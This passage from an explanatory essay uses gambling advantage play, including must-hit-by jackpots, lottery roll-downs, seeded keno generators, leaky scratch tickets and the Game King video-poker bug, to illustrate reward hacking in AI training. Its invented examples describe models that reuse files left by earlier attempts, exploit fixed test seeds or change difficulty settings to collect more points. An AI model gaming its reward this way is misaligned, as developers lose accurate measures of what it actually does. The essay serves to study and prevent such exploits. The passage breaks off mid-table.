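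The same arithmetic applies to model training, although the gaming sources do not discuss it. A casino is protected because ordinary gamblers keep making mistakes, and their losses pay for the experts' winnings. A developer lacks that protection because a model that starts out playing like an ordinary gambler can become an expert during training. A developer who samples attempts from an untrained model and finds hardly any exploits has measured the return only for that model, and training will change how it plays.

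Finding the best available play is also much harder in training than in video poker. Video poker allows only 32 choices per hand, and a computer can try them all. A coding task accepts almost any text, so an audit usually depends on how well its attackers search. Ruling out exploits would require knowing something about every program that earns full marks, not just the reference solution. The average score under a reward function, like the average return on a video poker machine, is therefore a poor guide to what the best available play can earn.

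## Edges from state that earlier play leaves behind

A video poker expert earns an edge by holding the right cards. Most slot machines offer no such choices, but some carry a growing jackpot or collected symbols over from one wager to the next. On these machines, the skill is in choosing when to play. A machine whose lifetime RTP is correct and well below 100% can still have an expected return above 100% on the next bet.

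The Mills Futurity, a slot machine from 1936, returns the ten lost coins after ten losses in a row, and a pointer at the top shows the number of losses so far. If three plays in four lose (an invented figure), a player who finds the pointer at nine has a 75% chance of collecting ten coins, so the award alone makes a one-coin bet worth 7.5 coins. Nine of the ten coins come from whoever played before.

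*A Markovian slot machine and Parrondo's paradox* (Ethier and Lee, 2010) also describes a hidden cycle. A cam inside the machine steps through ten positions, and the reels pay generously in two of them and very little in the other eight. The cam and the pointer together have 100 possible states. Ethier and Lee proved that over a long run the average payout settles on the same figure whatever state the machine starts in. A laboratory could correctly certify that figure, but it would be an average over all 100 states, and each coin is played in only one of them.

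They also analyzed a hypothetical two-armed machine that pays the refund after ten losses in a row with either arm. Each arm returns exactly 100% to anyone who uses only that arm. Players who switch between the arms at random lose money in the long run, but a player with the right strategy can beat the machine. Testing each arm separately would not reveal either result.

### Jackpots that grow

On an ordinary progressive machine, a small part of every bet goes into a jackpot, which grows until someone wins it. The chance of winning stays the same, so the return rises with the prize. The three-outcome game described earlier breaks even once its large prize reaches 10 credits. Its lifetime RTP is an average over every bet between one jackpot and the next, including the many that people make when the prize is small.

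A must-hit-by jackpot has a stated maximum. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Must-Hit-By (MHB)* lists three settings for one such game: the starting amount, the maximum, and the rate at which wagers raise the jackpot meter. A random number generator picks a trigger value in advance, and the player whose bet pushes the meter past that value wins. As the meter approaches the maximum, the prize grows and the next bet becomes more likely to win it.

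The gambling mathematics website Wizard of Odds gives a formula for the meter reading at which such a machine becomes worth playing:

t = m(h + r) / (h + 2r)

Here m is the cap, h is the house edge, and r is the share of each wager added to the meter. With a cap of $500, a house edge of 9% and 1% of each wager added to the meter, t = 500 × 0.10 / 0.11, or about $455.

The formula comes from comparing the expected loss on one more dollar with the jackpot money it can expect to win. If h is the house edge after counting the meter's growth as money returned to players, the machine keeps h + r of each dollar, leaving out the jackpot, or 10% here. One more dollar raises the meter by r dollars. The trigger is equally likely to be anywhere in the remaining distance, m − t, so that dollar has an r / (m − t) chance of winning the prize of t. The bet breaks even when t × r / (m − t) equals h + r, which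 rearranges into the formula.

If the jackpot starts from zero, these figures describe a machine with a lifetime RTP of 91%. Its return at any given moment can be very different:

| Meter | Chance that the next dollar wins | Return on the next dollar |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1 in 50,000 | 90% |
| $250 | 1 in 25,000 | 91% |
| $400 | 1 in 10,000 | 94% |
| $455 | 1 in 4,500 | 100% |
| $475 | 1 in 2,500 | 109% |
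| $490 | 1 in 1,000 | 139% |

Only about one jackpot in 11 reaches $455, and players place less than 1% of their bets, by value, when the jackpot is above that amount. The profitable moments therefore have little effect on the lifetime average.

The formula considers one bet at a time. A player who stays until the jackpot is won also gets the better bets later, and on the same assumptions would break even by starting at about $409, provided nobody else took over the machine. At $420 the next dollar loses money on average, but a session that starts there has an expected profit of about $60. A tester who checked each bet separately would miss that profit.

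All of this assumes that the jackpot is equally likely to fall anywhere between its starting value and the cap. According to the Wizard of Odds, that seems to be true of every manufacturer except AGS, whose jackpots almost never fall until the meter is close to the cap. A rumour among advantage players, repeated on the site, is that AGS jackpots with a $5,000 cap rarely fall below $4,990. With the same house edge and meter rate as before, the formula would give a starting point of $4,545. Moving the meter from there to $4,990 would take $44,500 in bets and cost $4,450 on average, which is most of the prize.

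The target also depends on numbers that customers may not know. *Why Slots Are Beatable*, a guide by a former slot advantage player, shows a machine with a $500 cap and a meter at $455.71, and says it is not yet profitable. This is consistent with the formula, because the target would be $475 if, for instance, the meter rose by 0.5% of wagers instead of 1%.

### Symbols and multipliers that players abandon

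Ultimate X is a video poker game in which a player can bet ten credits instead of five. The extra five credits give the player a chance to earn multipliers, which increase the winnings on the next hand, but they don't improve the prizes on the current one. If the player cashes out and leaves before the next hand, the multipliers stay on the screen. The next person can then bet only five credits and still use the multipliers that the previous player paid for. If a hand returns 95% on average (an invented figure), a multiplier that doubles its winnings raises the return to 190%.

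Golden Egypt, a slot game, collects coins above its reels. Two coins above a reel turn the whole reel wild for the next two spins, so it can stand for other symbols. The guide reports the Wizard of Odds' advice to play only when the first three positions hold at least two coins. Its author now waits for three, only because a more knowledgeable player advised it. Casinos can change the RTP of some machines, and the guide describes cautious play as a defence against not knowing the true figure.

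Some machines only appear to store something from earlier play. On the original version of Fu Dai, pots of coins swell as people play, but their size does not indicate when a bonus will come. According to the guide, other versions of the game can be beaten, so even an experienced player may not be able to recognize a beatable machine from the picture. The author estimates that 20% to 25% of machines in American casinos are beatable at some point. This is one player's guess, but Huntington Press' *Breaking the Slot Code*, published in April 2026, covers 25 such games.

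A training environment can have abandoned multipliers of its own. Suppose that a coding environment fails to delete a model's files between attempts. One attempt solves the task honestly, and the next finds the finished program and submits it. An auditor who ran a single attempt in a clean copy of the environment would find nothing wrong, because the flaw appears only after an earlier attempt has left something behind. (The example is invented, and none of the gambling sources draws the comparison.)

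### Who pays for the edge

On a machine with persistent state, an expert player's winnings come mostly from other customers, whereas an expert at full-pay Deuces Wild wins money from the casino and leaves everyone else's odds unchanged. *How Should Casinos Address Slot Advantage Play?* (2025), an article by Tangam Systems, which sells software to casinos, gives this as a reason operators can be slow to see a problem, since the games still make money. The article describes the main targets as games that take hundreds or thousands of spins to become profitable for players, because a game that resets within a few spins offers little to collect.

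Cardno, who is at another casino software firm, makes the same argument in *Persistent Games and Advantage Players*. The machine's overall hold (the share of wagers it keeps) stays the same, but regular customers fund bonuses that advantage players collect, and then play the machine after it has returned to its less generous states. Cardno adds that many advantage players remove their loyalty cards just before a big payout, so the casino's records show them as constant losers.

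Both firms sell analysis to casinos and have an interest in making the problem sound serious. Tangam says that in many instances advantage players take hundreds of thousands of dollars a month, but neither article measures how far ordinary players' returns fall. Arithmetic suggests that the effect varies a great deal between games. On the must-hit-by machine in the table, if advantage players made every bet above $455, everyone else's return would fall only from 91% to 90.8%. But suppose that another game has a lifetime RTP of 90%, and that players bet a tenth of the money when the game is in states that return 120%. If advantage players make all of those bets, everyone else gets 86.7%, although the machine as a whole still returns the 90% that the laboratory certified.

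If a game permanently retains a state, GLI's draft standard for online games applies the minimum payout requirement to each state the player can reach, so a high-paying state cannot make up for one that returns less than the minimum. This protects a player who arrives just after someone else has collected the bonus, or who never gets far enough to earn it.

Like the general payout floor, this rule has no matching ceiling. With a 75% minimum and a lifetime RTP of 90%, a game could return 75% on nine-tenths of the money wagered and 225% on the rest. It would comply and still be extremely attractive to advantage players. For a reward function, the useful part of the rule is that it requires checking each reachable state separately.

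### Cash WinFall

Massachusetts introduced a lottery game called Cash WinFall in 2004. Players chose six numbers on a $2 ticket. The jackpot had a limit of $2 million. If nobody won it at that level, the money "rolled down" into the smaller prizes, making them five to ten times larger. A ticket with five correct numbers normally won $4,000 but could win more than $40,000 in a roll-down.

James Harvey, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), noticed this in January 2005 while comparing lotteries for a final-year project. Within a few days he had worked out that the game could be profitable, according to an extract from the state Inspector General's report that the MIT student newspaper printed as *Inspector General's Report on 'MIT Group'* (2012). He visited the lottery's headquarters to ask for the game's rules, and a conversation with an official there supported his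 analysis. About 50 people then put in $20 each for the next roll-down, and the group turned $1,000 into about $3,000.

Other groups found the same edge. The Tech's *Lottery officials knew about Cash WinFall's flaws* (2012) reports the Inspector General's finding that the syndicates spent about $40 million over seven years and won an estimated $48 million. A group that bought at least $600,000 in tickets could expect a profit of 15% to 20% in a roll-down. Buying that many tickets made the result more predictable because it spread the group's numbers across the possible draws, but a group could still lose if someone else hit the jackpot. The Inspector General estimated that the MIT group alone bet $17 million to $18 million and made at least $3.5 million before tax.

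Lottery rules did not allow computer-generated betting slips, so the students filled them in by hand. Processing 10,000 tickets could take a shop several hours, and many shops refused to do it.

At first the groups waited for the jackpot to get close to $2 million. In August 2010 the MIT group caused a roll-down by itself by buying about 700,000 tickets, enough to push the jackpot to the limit, before other syndicates knew a roll-down was coming. The group bought more than 80% of the tickets for that draw and cashed 860 of the 983 winning tickets worth $600 or more. Officials had previously concluded that nobody could win nearly the whole jackpot this way.

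A group with enough money could trigger a roll-down when it chose, so an estimate of how often roll-downs would happen based on ordinary sales would have been wrong. This makes the lottery a better warning for AI developers than a jackpot that players simply wait for, because a policy can also learn to steer towards whichever state gives the most reward, as the boat in the racing game did.

Lottery officials had known about the syndicates since 2005 and mostly welcomed the revenue. One supervisor asked in an email, "How do I become part of the club when I retire?" The lottery's finance department approved the extra sales in the shops that the MIT group used, but did not tell the staff who predicted jackpots for the public.

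An existing rule could have prevented most of this. Each lottery terminal had a limit of $5,000 in bets a day, so a $600,000 purchase would have needed 120 terminals for a day, or a few terminals for several weeks. But the lottery granted waivers, and stopped only after *The Boston Globe* reported on the syndicates in 2011. It then cut the limit for Cash WinFall to $2,500. These changes ended the large-scale betting, and the state withdrew the game in early 2012.

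The lottery made a profit throughout, since it took its share of every ticket. The Massachusetts Office of the State Treasurer's *Comment on Report by Office of the Inspector General* lists among the report's findings that the design "was not flawed", that it worked as intended, and that all players had the same odds and qualified for the same payouts. It also acknowledges that the syndicates were likely to claim an "inordinately large share" of the prize money. The Boston Globe's *Mass. Lottery Officials Helped High Rollers See Windfalls* (2012), a reprint of the newspaper's investigation, says that regular bettors bore the cost.

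The two accounts are compatible. In any one draw, a syndicate's ticket was no better than anyone else's. But the money that rolled down came from tickets people had bought in ordinary weeks, when the odds were worse. Someone who played every week helped fill the jackpot but collected only a small part of it. Checking that each ticket had equal odds would not reveal this transfer, because it happened between draws.

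### The Texas jackpot of April 2023

A lottery without a roll-down can also become profitable for players if its jackpot grows large enough. In that case a group can buy every combination, which Moffitt and Ziemba (2018) call "buying the pot" in *Does it Pay to Buy the Pot in the Canadian 6/49 Lotto?* The Canadian game has 13,983,816 combinations at $3 each, so buying them all costs about $42 million. The lottery keeps 60% of sales, but they calculate that when other players bet $30 million, buying every combination has a positive expected return once the jackpot carried over from earlier draws exceeds about $37 million.

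The main risk is having to share the jackpot. If other players choose at random and buy as many tickets as there are combinations, a group that holds every combination can expect to keep about 63% of the jackpot. Moffitt and Ziemba thought many large lotteries were safe from such groups because nobody could buy so many tickets in time. They mention one syndicate that managed to buy only 70% or 85% of the combinations, depending on the account. It was lucky, and reportedly won about $27 million after betting about $5 million.

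In Texas, a group operating as Rook TX managed to buy nearly all of the 25,827,165 combinations in the Lotto Texas draw of April 22, 2023, for roughly $26 million, according to KERA News' *Former Texas Lottery chief heads to court* (2026). Four shops processed the tickets over several days. The advertised jackpot was $95 million, which the group took as a single payment of $57.8 million before tax. Half of that payment would have covered the cost if one other ticket had also won.

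The edge came from money that earlier players had left in the jackpot. Customers spent more than $138 million on tickets as the jackpot grew, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas Lottery ticket sales to third-party services fuel controversy* (2025). The shops asked for dozens of extra terminals to print the tickets, and the Texas Lottery Commission, which ran the lottery, supplied terminals and ticket paper without flagging the requests. The commission initially found no violation of state law or lottery rules, but investigators later determined that some shops had used unauthorised QR codes to enter the bets.

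Buying every combination was not necessarily illegal in itself, and nobody needed to predict or alter the draw. The payout rule worked as written, but an assumption about how fast anyone could place bets proved false, partly because the commission supplied the equipment. A developer makes a similar assumption when they expect an exploit to be too slow or take too much computing power for a model to attempt. Better tools or more computing power could make that assumption false too.

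Jerry Reed, who won a $7.5 million Lotto Texas jackpot the following month, says he lost money. Texas Scorecard's *Texas Business Court Takes Up $95 Million Lottery Rigging Lawsuit* reports that his lawsuit alleges an illegal scheme and argues that his prize should have been $95 million larger. Without Rook TX, the jackpot might have kept growing until Reed won it, but another player could have won it first.

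Texas lawmakers responded in June 2025 with a law that abolished the commission from September 1 and moved the lottery to the state's licensing department. The law also banned courier services, which buy tickets for online customers, and made it a misdemeanour to sell one person more than 100 tickets in a single transaction. Under that limit, the 2023 purchase would have taken about a quarter of a million transactions. The limit makes bulk buying much harder, but a jackpot can still grow larger than the cost of buying every combination.

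The criminal case is about the commission's conduct. A grand jury indicted Gary Grief, its former executive director, in April 2026 for abuse of official capacity. Prosecutors dismissed that case within days, but a second grand jury indicted him and the defunct commission in May. In August, the district attorney's office announced new indictments against both (Evans, 2026, *Former Texas Lottery Commission, director face new indictments in Travis County*). The Travis County District Attorney's Office (2026) says the commission misused government resources in connection with the draw and Grief authorised its conduct. Grief denies wrongdoing, and his lawyer calls the prosecution politically motivated.

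The affair may end the lottery itself. The 2025 law let it continue until at least 2029, but on December 3, 2026, *Texas bills would end the lottery or ban drawing games* (Ardary, 2026) reported two new bills in the state Senate. One would abolish the lottery, and the other would limit it to games without drawings, which would rule out Lotto Texas.

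## Random number tests and leaked outcomes

Rook TX bought nearly every combination because it couldn't know which one would win. A player who can predict a game's result needs far less money. Regulators try to prevent prediction by testing random number generators, but the basic test measures only how often each outcome occurs, and outcomes can occur exactly as often as they should and still be predictable.

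### What a chi-squared test measures

The Nevada Gaming Control Board's technical standards, as amended in February 2026, require a machine's random selection process to meet "95 percent confidence limits" on a chi-squared test of fit. The test compares how many times each outcome occurred with how many times it was expected to occur. For each outcome, the tester squares the difference between the two counts and divides by the expected count, then adds up the results. A larger total indicates a worse fit.

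Suppose someone rolls a die 600 times, so that each face should come up about 100 times (invented results):

| Face | Rolls | Difference from 100 | Squared difference / 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | −10 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 110 | +10 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 95 | −5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 105 | +5 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 88 | −12 | 1.44 |
| 6 | 112 | +12 | 1.44 |

The last column adds up to 5.38. A fair die gives a total above 11.07 in only 5% of such experiments, so this die passes.

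A fair die therefore fails one test in 20. A perfect generator has only a 36% chance of passing all 20 of 20 independent tests, so a laboratory that runs many tests needs a way to decide when a failure is just bad luck. A loaded die can also pass if the sample is small. If one face came up 130 times in 600 rolls and the others 94 times each, the total would be 10.8, just under the limit. With 6,000 rolls in the same proportions, it would be 108, and the die would fail by a wide margin.

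Laboratories therefore need a lot of data. Gaming Laboratories International's *GLI Standards Composite Submission Requirements* (2016) gives the example of a game that picks five numbers between 1 and 49. The laboratory must be able to generate 51 million sets of five for this game, using a tool the manufacturer supplies. Some games need hundreds of millions of draws, which can take hours to months to collect.

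A simple count ignores the order of the outcomes, however much data it covers. A die that came up 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 over and over would score zero, the best possible fit. L'Ecuyer (2016), in *Random Number Generators*, separates two properties that random bits should have. Uniformity means that each bit is 1 half the time. If the bits are also independent, each of the eight possible groups of three bits has a probability of 1/8, whatever came before. A tester can look for dependence by counting pairs or longer groups, and with the repeating die would soon notice that a 2 followed every 1. Noble and Sugden (2004), in *Randomness tests for large samples of Keno numbers*, checked nine aspects of randomness in the numbers from a state-wide keno game, whose generator used electronic noise, and the numbers passed.

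Passing many such tests doesn't rule out prediction. Suppose someone rolls a fair die 600 times, writes down the results, and programs a machine to replay them every day. Those results are as likely to pass each test as any other 600 rolls of the die, but a player with a copy knows them all in advance.

### The same numbers every morning

Something very similar happened at the Montreal Casino in 1994. Its electronic keno game drew 20 numbers out of 80, and players bet $2 to $5 on which would come up. On April 10, a computer consultant named Daniel Corriveau matched 19 of the 20 numbers twice in a row and won $200,000 each time, according to the Toronto Star's *'Computer nerd' outsmarts casino* (1994). Someone who picks 20 numbers at random matches exactly 19 about once in 2.9 quadrillion draws. The casino shut the game down and withheld the money while it investigated.

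Much of Corriveau's method was record-keeping, though he credited chaos theory. He had visited the casino about a dozen times over four months, written down the winning numbers, and found the same 19 numbers in two of 240 draws. If the draws had been random, the chance of any such match would have been about one in 100 billion.

A chi-squared test on how often each number appeared could easily have missed the repetition. Each number should come up about 60 times in 240 draws, and replacing one draw with a copy of another changes each number's count by at most one. Corriveau instead compared whole draws with each other.

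The game's generator was a program that calculated its numbers from a starting value, called a seed. The World Lottery Association's *Random chance is the essence of the lottery* explains that the seed completely determines the sequence, so a generator that restarts with the same seed repeats the same numbers. This is apparently what happened in Montreal. *Electronic Keno Game*, an unsigned web page that retells an account by Steve Bourie, gives the fullest explanation. Such machines had worked reliably for years in Las Vegas, where casinos never closed and the machines stayed on. The Montreal staff switched theirs off every night, and each morning it restarted from the same seed.

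That explanation is plausible, since the Montreal Casino did not open around the clock until 1997. A 1996 mailing-list discussion, *another thought about random numbers*, describes a brand of keno machine that reset to the same seed whenever it lost power, though this may be a second-hand version of the same story.

The accounts differ on how much Corriveau won. The Toronto Star reported two wins worth $400,000, and The Gazette's *Double jackpot leads casino to shut game* (1994) also counted two. The web page lists three such wins and some smaller ones, worth $620,000 in all. According to the page, the casino paid Corriveau after a 17-day inquiry, which included a police investigation and a lie-detector test, and never reopened the electronic game. The newspapers published their reports before the inquiry ended, so they may have missed some of the winnings, but the web page is a much weaker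 source.

Nevada's standards address this fault by prohibiting software generators from using a static seed at startup in machines approved before January 1, 2027. Statistical testing is a poor substitute for this rule because a laboratory that never restarted the machine during the test would see one long sequence that appeared random.

A training environment can have the same fault. If a verifier generates its test cases from a fixed seed, the cases may look random but will be as fixed as the three lists in the sorting example. (This parallel is an interpretation, as are the others below.)

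### Predicting a generator while it runs

Changing the seed doesn't help if players can work out the generator's position from the results they see. Turner and Horbay described the usual formula in *How do slot machines and other electronic gambling machines actually work?* (2004). The program multiplies the current number by one constant, adds a second, divides by a third and keeps the remainder. That remainder supplies the random number and becomes the starting point for the next one.

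Turner and Horbay's toy random number generator multiplies by 3, adds 5, divides by 7 and keeps the remainder. From a seed of 12, it produces 6, 2, 4, 3, 0 and 5, and then starts again at 6. Anyone who sees a 2 knows that a 4 comes next. Real machines use much larger constants. Turner and Horbay calculate that if the sequence ran to about four billion numbers, a player making 25-cent bets would lose roughly $33 million while waiting for it to repeat.

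Turner and Horbay argued that timing made even this formula unpredictable in practice. The generator runs constantly, even when no one is playing, and the machine uses only the numbers that come up at the millisecond when the player presses the button. They thought even a cycle of seven might be enough to produce a random experience, since the player can't tell how many numbers have gone by. Nevada's rules for machines approved before 2027 rely partly on the same idea. The generator must advance at least 100 times a second on average, and the machine may not draw numbers for future play.

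But this protection works only as long as nobody knows where the generator is in its sequence. In *Hacking Slot Machines by Reverse-Engineering the Random Number Generators* (August 2017), the security writer Bruce Schneier quoted a report on a man called Alex who had reverse-engineered the generators in certain slot machines. Alex's agents looked for those machines in casinos from Poland to Macau to Peru, filmed them with their phones, and sent the video to an office in St. Petersburg. There, Alex and his assistants used it to work out when the odds would briefly turn in the player's favour.

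Once someone knows both the formula and the current position, continuous running offers little protection, because the program will follow the same formula at a more or less steady rate. The symbols could still appear in exactly the right proportions. Melia, of the security firm QuintessenceLabs, blames inherent flaws in the generators of certain machines and adds that most encryption keys also depend on numbers of this kind. (It is doubtful whether this counts as advantage play. The agents did not alter the machines, but they used devices, which Nevada forbids even for counting cards.)

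Nevada will require machines approved from January 1, 2027 to use "cryptographically secure" random number generators. The Nevada Gaming Control Board defines these as generators that resist compromise by someone who knows their past or current internal state, satisfy the next-bit test, and pass specified randomness tests.

Despite its name, the next-bit test is a mathematical condition that a laboratory cannot run on a file of numbers. A generator meets it if no practical method, including those nobody has thought of yet, can use all the previous bits to guess the next one correctly noticeably more than half the time. Unlike a payout floor, the condition limits what the best player can do, which makes it a much better model for preventing reward hacking. It is also harder to prove, because the evidence has to come from analysing the generator's design and usually rests on an assumption that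 some calculation is too hard for any real computer.

Nevada also requires the new generators to pass a recognised battery of statistical tests, such as Diehard, Dieharder or NIST SP 800-22. A battery checks for many kinds of pattern and can expose a badly built generator. But a recorded list of good random numbers would probably pass it, as it would the chi-squared test.

Only the list for machines approved before 2027 explicitly bans static seeds, although a secure generator that restarted from the same seed every morning would still repeat its numbers. The definition probably rules this out, because anyone who knew yesterday's internal states could predict today's results, but it leaves more to the laboratory's interpretation than the old rule did.

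The Alcohol and Gaming Commission of Ontario (AGCO) applied a similar rule earlier, to newly developed gaming software submitted after July 1, 2020. AGCO's *Gaming Device Control Programs* requires that it be "computationally impossible to predict or estimate future values" for a person who has the generator's initial state or a sequence of its past values. The generator must also periodically modify its own state with randomness from an external source. Otherwise, anyone who knew the initial state could predict future values by running the same program.

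Ontario's rules also list unpredictability separately from statistical independence and uniform distribution, and the output must show all three. The cryptographic requirement applies only to generators that alone determine a game's outcome, so it doesn't cover, for instance, one that controls a fan blowing a ball onto a roulette wheel.

Both rules apply to new submissions, so older generators may stay in casinos for years. (Nevada has a separate rule for hardware generators, which must keep checking their own output.)

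Unlike a player such as Alex, a laboratory can read the code. Gaming Laboratories International reviews the source code as well as the statistics to understand the generator and deal with potential weaknesses. Its conclusion applies only to the exact files it has identified, and if those change, it must examine the reasons before the conclusion can apply again. Ontario requires an independent review that traces the code from the generator to the outcome and confirms that nothing else can change the result. These reviews seem more likely than a larger sample to catch a predictable formula, if the reviewer asks what an outsider could work out from the results.

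### Outcomes that exist before the player bets

An unpredictable generator doesn't help if a player can find out what it has already produced. For example, a video poker machine might shuffle the whole deck before it deals the first card. Nevada requires games that draw a set of outcomes in advance to keep those outcomes inaccessible.

A related rule covers mystery jackpots and bonuses. If a machine uses weighted tables to determine the winner or the winning amount, the event that triggers the prize must not be predictable. The standard doesn't specify how much a player may know before a trigger counts as predictable, so it's unclear how the rule applies to the must-hit-by jackpots described earlier. The player can't see the trigger value, but knows that it lies between the current meter and the maximum. If a manufacturer also weights the trigger heavily towards the maximum, as players suspect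 AGS of doing, the value is even easier to guess.

Lottery scratch tickets also have predetermined outcomes, hidden under a layer of latex. Lehrer (2011), in *Cracking the Scratch Lottery Code*, recounts that in June 2003 Mohan Srivastava, a geological statistician in Toronto, scratched some old tickets he had been given as a joke and won $3 on a tic-tac-toe game.

Open's *The Man Who Cracked a Lottery* describes a game in which each ticket had eight visible tic-tac-toe boards filled with numbers from 1 to 39, and 24 more numbers hidden under latex. A player scratched off the latex and won if three of the hidden numbers formed a line on one of the boards. Srivastava reasoned that the visible numbers couldn't be completely random, because the lottery had to control how many tickets won. He concluded that a program must have arranged them to create what he called "the illusion of randomness".

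The boards had 72 squares for 39 possible numbers, so many numbers appeared more than once. Srivastava noticed that the numbers that appeared only once were almost always under the latex as well. A ticket with three of these numbers in a line was therefore probably a winner, and a customer could see this without scratching it. He calculated that the rule held 95% of the time, according to a newspaper report reproduced by gaddeswarup (2011) in *From Toronto man cracked the code to scratch-lottery tickets*.

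He estimated that he could have won about $600 a day by buying and scratching tickets full time, according to Neatorama's *a statistician solves a scratch lottery code* (2011). But he preferred his consulting work and told the Ontario Lottery and Gaming Corporation about the flaw. The corporation withdrew the game a day later according to Gizmodo, or within days according to the newspaper. The newspaper called this the corporation's first recall over a flaw that a customer had found.

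The share of winning tickets could have been exactly right. Suppose a lottery prints 100 one-dollar tickets and 25 of them win $2.40 each, for a return of 60%. One customer uses the visible numbers to pick 20 tickets, 19 of which win, and gets back $45.60 for $20. Everyone else spends $80 on the remaining tickets and gets back $14.40, or 18%. An auditor who counted the winners would still find all 25 and confirm the 60% return.

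Withdrawing one game left the problem in others. Srivastava found that a variation of his method at least doubled his chances of picking winners in several similar games. Ross Dalton, president of the ticket printer Gtech Printing, told *WIRED* that "breakability" was a main concern.

The Auditor General of Ontario reported in 2019 that the province's lottery corporation later hired an outside firm to assess the random number generator in its lottery system. The report also found that security practices in the province's gambling systems could still improve. The AGCO (2025) lottery standards also include a chapter on random number generators. However, a better generator alone might not have prevented the leak in the tic-tac-toe tickets, because it came from how the program arranged the numbers around the winning lines.

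In all three cases, testing the distribution of outcomes would not have tested what a player could learn about the next outcome. Corriveau learned about it from earlier draws, Alex from video of the machine, and Srivastava from the front of the ticket. A multiple-choice training environment could leak answers much as the ticket did. If the correct answer is usually the longest one, a model can score well without reading the question, even if the designer has spread the correct answers evenly over A, B, C and D and confirmed this with a chi-squared test.

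## Software faults, promotions and insiders that testing missed

In 2009 two video poker players exploited a software fault that let them raise their bet after they had already won. The software had been approved, and casinos had been using it for almost seven years.

### The Game King fault

The Game King, a machine made by International Game Technology (IGT), offers several kinds of video poker. Players can switch between games and choose how much a credit is worth. In September 2002, IGT released a new version of the software with a series of subtle errors that neither laboratory testing nor a review of the source code found. The errors passed into later versions and eventually affected 99 programs on thousands of machines around the world.

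John Kane, a management consultant and heavy gambler, found the fault by accident in late April 2009. He had been switching between games at the Fremont casino in Las Vegas, and when he pressed the cash-out button, the machine displayed a jackpot of more than $1,000, even though he hadn't played a new hand. He told a casino employee about the mistake, but the employee thought he was joking and paid him. Kane called his friend Andre Nestor, who flew in from Pennsylvania. After seven hours at the machines, they could reproduce the fault at will.

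TribLIVE's *How 2 video-poker players hit casinos for $500,000-plus* explains the cause, based on a court filing by the defence. Under certain conditions, the machine "re-evaluated" an earlier winning hand at a credit value the player selected later. A flush might pay 25 credits, which is $25 for someone who bet five $1 credits. If the machine then valued each credit at $20, it paid $500 on a $5 bet. The cards were random and the number of credits was correct, so a laboratory that checked only those would have found nothing wrong.

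Kane and Nestor could collect the same win more than once. They could even collect on a hand that another customer had left on the screen, much as Ultimate X players use multipliers that earlier players left behind.

For the first few weeks, Kane and Nestor could make the fault work only at the Fremont, though they tried a dozen other casinos. The fault required an optional feature called Double Up, which lets players bet their winnings on double or nothing. Most casinos left it off because it was unpopular. The two men discovered its role when a manager at the Fremont, suspicious of Kane's wins, turned Double Up off and the fault disappeared. After that, they asked staff at other casinos to turn it on, which any slot attendant could do.

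This largely explains why nobody had noticed the fault. It required Double Up, a choice of credit values and a switch between games after a win, so testing each feature separately would not have revealed it. Testing every combination is nearly impossible. To use invented figures, ten on-or-off settings give 1,024 configurations, and a player with 12 buttons can press them in about 430 million different sequences of eight. Seven years of public play presumably did less to expose the fault than one might expect, because Double Up was off in most casinos.

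Michael Cruz, the director of Pennsylvania's gaming laboratory, told TribLIVE that inspectors cannot anticipate everything that might happen in a casino. He compared the machines to Windows, which also needs regular updates. In *Gambling Equipment Testing*, Dasaro explains that staff at the Washington State Gambling Commission's laboratory identify potential issues, write a test script and then run it. Such a script covers the issues that someone has thought of. Dasaro also lists the difference between the laboratory and the live environment as a challenge for regulators.

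Laboratories may not get another chance to catch an old fault when later versions are approved. Under GLI's draft standard for online games, a regulator can adopt a programme that determines which changes to an approved component need testing, and the extent of testing depends on the nature and potential impact of the change. This saves a lot of work, but a fault in unchanged code can persist through successive revisions, and the Game King's errors may have survived this way.

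A training environment could have the same fault. Suppose that a model can choose between easy tasks worth 1 point and hard tasks worth 10, and that the environment reads the difficulty setting only when it awards the points. The model could then solve an easy task, change the setting and collect 10 points. Tests of the verifier would all pass, because the solution is correct. (The example is invented, and the comparisons with model training in the rest of this section are also interpretations.)

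On July 3, 2009, surveillance staff at the Silverton casino in Las Vegas noticed that Kane had won two jackpots with the same five cards. The FBI later put his winnings at more than $500,000 from eight casinos, including $225,240 from the Wynn. Nestor took about $152,000 home from Las Vegas. The president of the Meadows, a casino in Pennsylvania, said that Nestor also got almost $480,000 from its machines and that the casino recovered all of the money.

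An engineer at the Nevada Gaming Control Board watched the surveillance footage, experimented with a machine in the laboratory, and reproduced the fault within a few days. The Board evidently had the skill to find it, but until then nobody there had a reason to try that combination of settings and actions.

### How the charges ended

Pennsylvania prosecutors charged Nestor with 698 felonies but dropped the charges in 2011, when the federal government took over the case. Federal prosecutors in Las Vegas charged both men with conspiracy to commit wire fraud and with violating the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 law against hacking. They argued that casinos authorise customers to play only by the rules of poker, so anyone who knowingly exploited a bug exceeded their authorised access to the machine. The defence replied that players may press any available button and that the machine's software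 should enforce any limits.

After an appeals court rejected hacking charges in a different case, the judge ordered the prosecutors to justify their hacking charge, and they dropped it. GigaLaw's *Prosecutors Drop Hacking Charges in Video Poker Case* (2013) dates this to May 2013, after an 18-month legal battle. TribLIVE says July, but GigaLaw published its report on May 8. The prosecutors dropped the wire fraud charge on November 25. According to Softpedia's *They simply pressed a sequence of buttons* (2013), they had decided that the case should not go forward "in the interest of justice".

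Because the federal case never went to trial, no jury decided whether exploiting the fault was a crime. Nevada's definition of cheating includes altering the criteria that determine a payment. Raising the value of a hand after winning it arguably does that, yet Kane and Nestor used only the controls available to every customer. The distinction between reward gaming and reward tampering is just as hard to apply to a model that uses only permitted tools but, in doing so, changes how the environment calculates its score.

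### Rebates on losses

A game can work as approved and still lose the casino money because of a promotion the casino runs alongside it. GLI's draft leaves external promotional credits and prizes out of the certified percentage unless the game cannot operate without them. This is reasonable, because a laboratory tests the game and an operator can change its promotions at any time. But it means the certified percentage may differ from what a player gets.

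In the months up to April 2011, a gambler named Don Johnson won about $15 million at blackjack from three Atlantic City casinos, reportedly without counting cards. The casinos were competing for customers who bet large amounts, and Johnson negotiated a 20% rebate on his losses and rules that lowered the house edge to about 0.25%.

A simplified version of the game shows what the rebate is worth. Suppose a player makes even-money bets of $100,000 with a house edge of 0.25%, and leaves when he or she is $500,000 ahead or behind. A visit lasts 25 bets on average.

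| Result of the visit | Probability | Without rebate | With 20% rebate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player reaches the winning limit | 49.375% | +$500,000 | +$500,000 |
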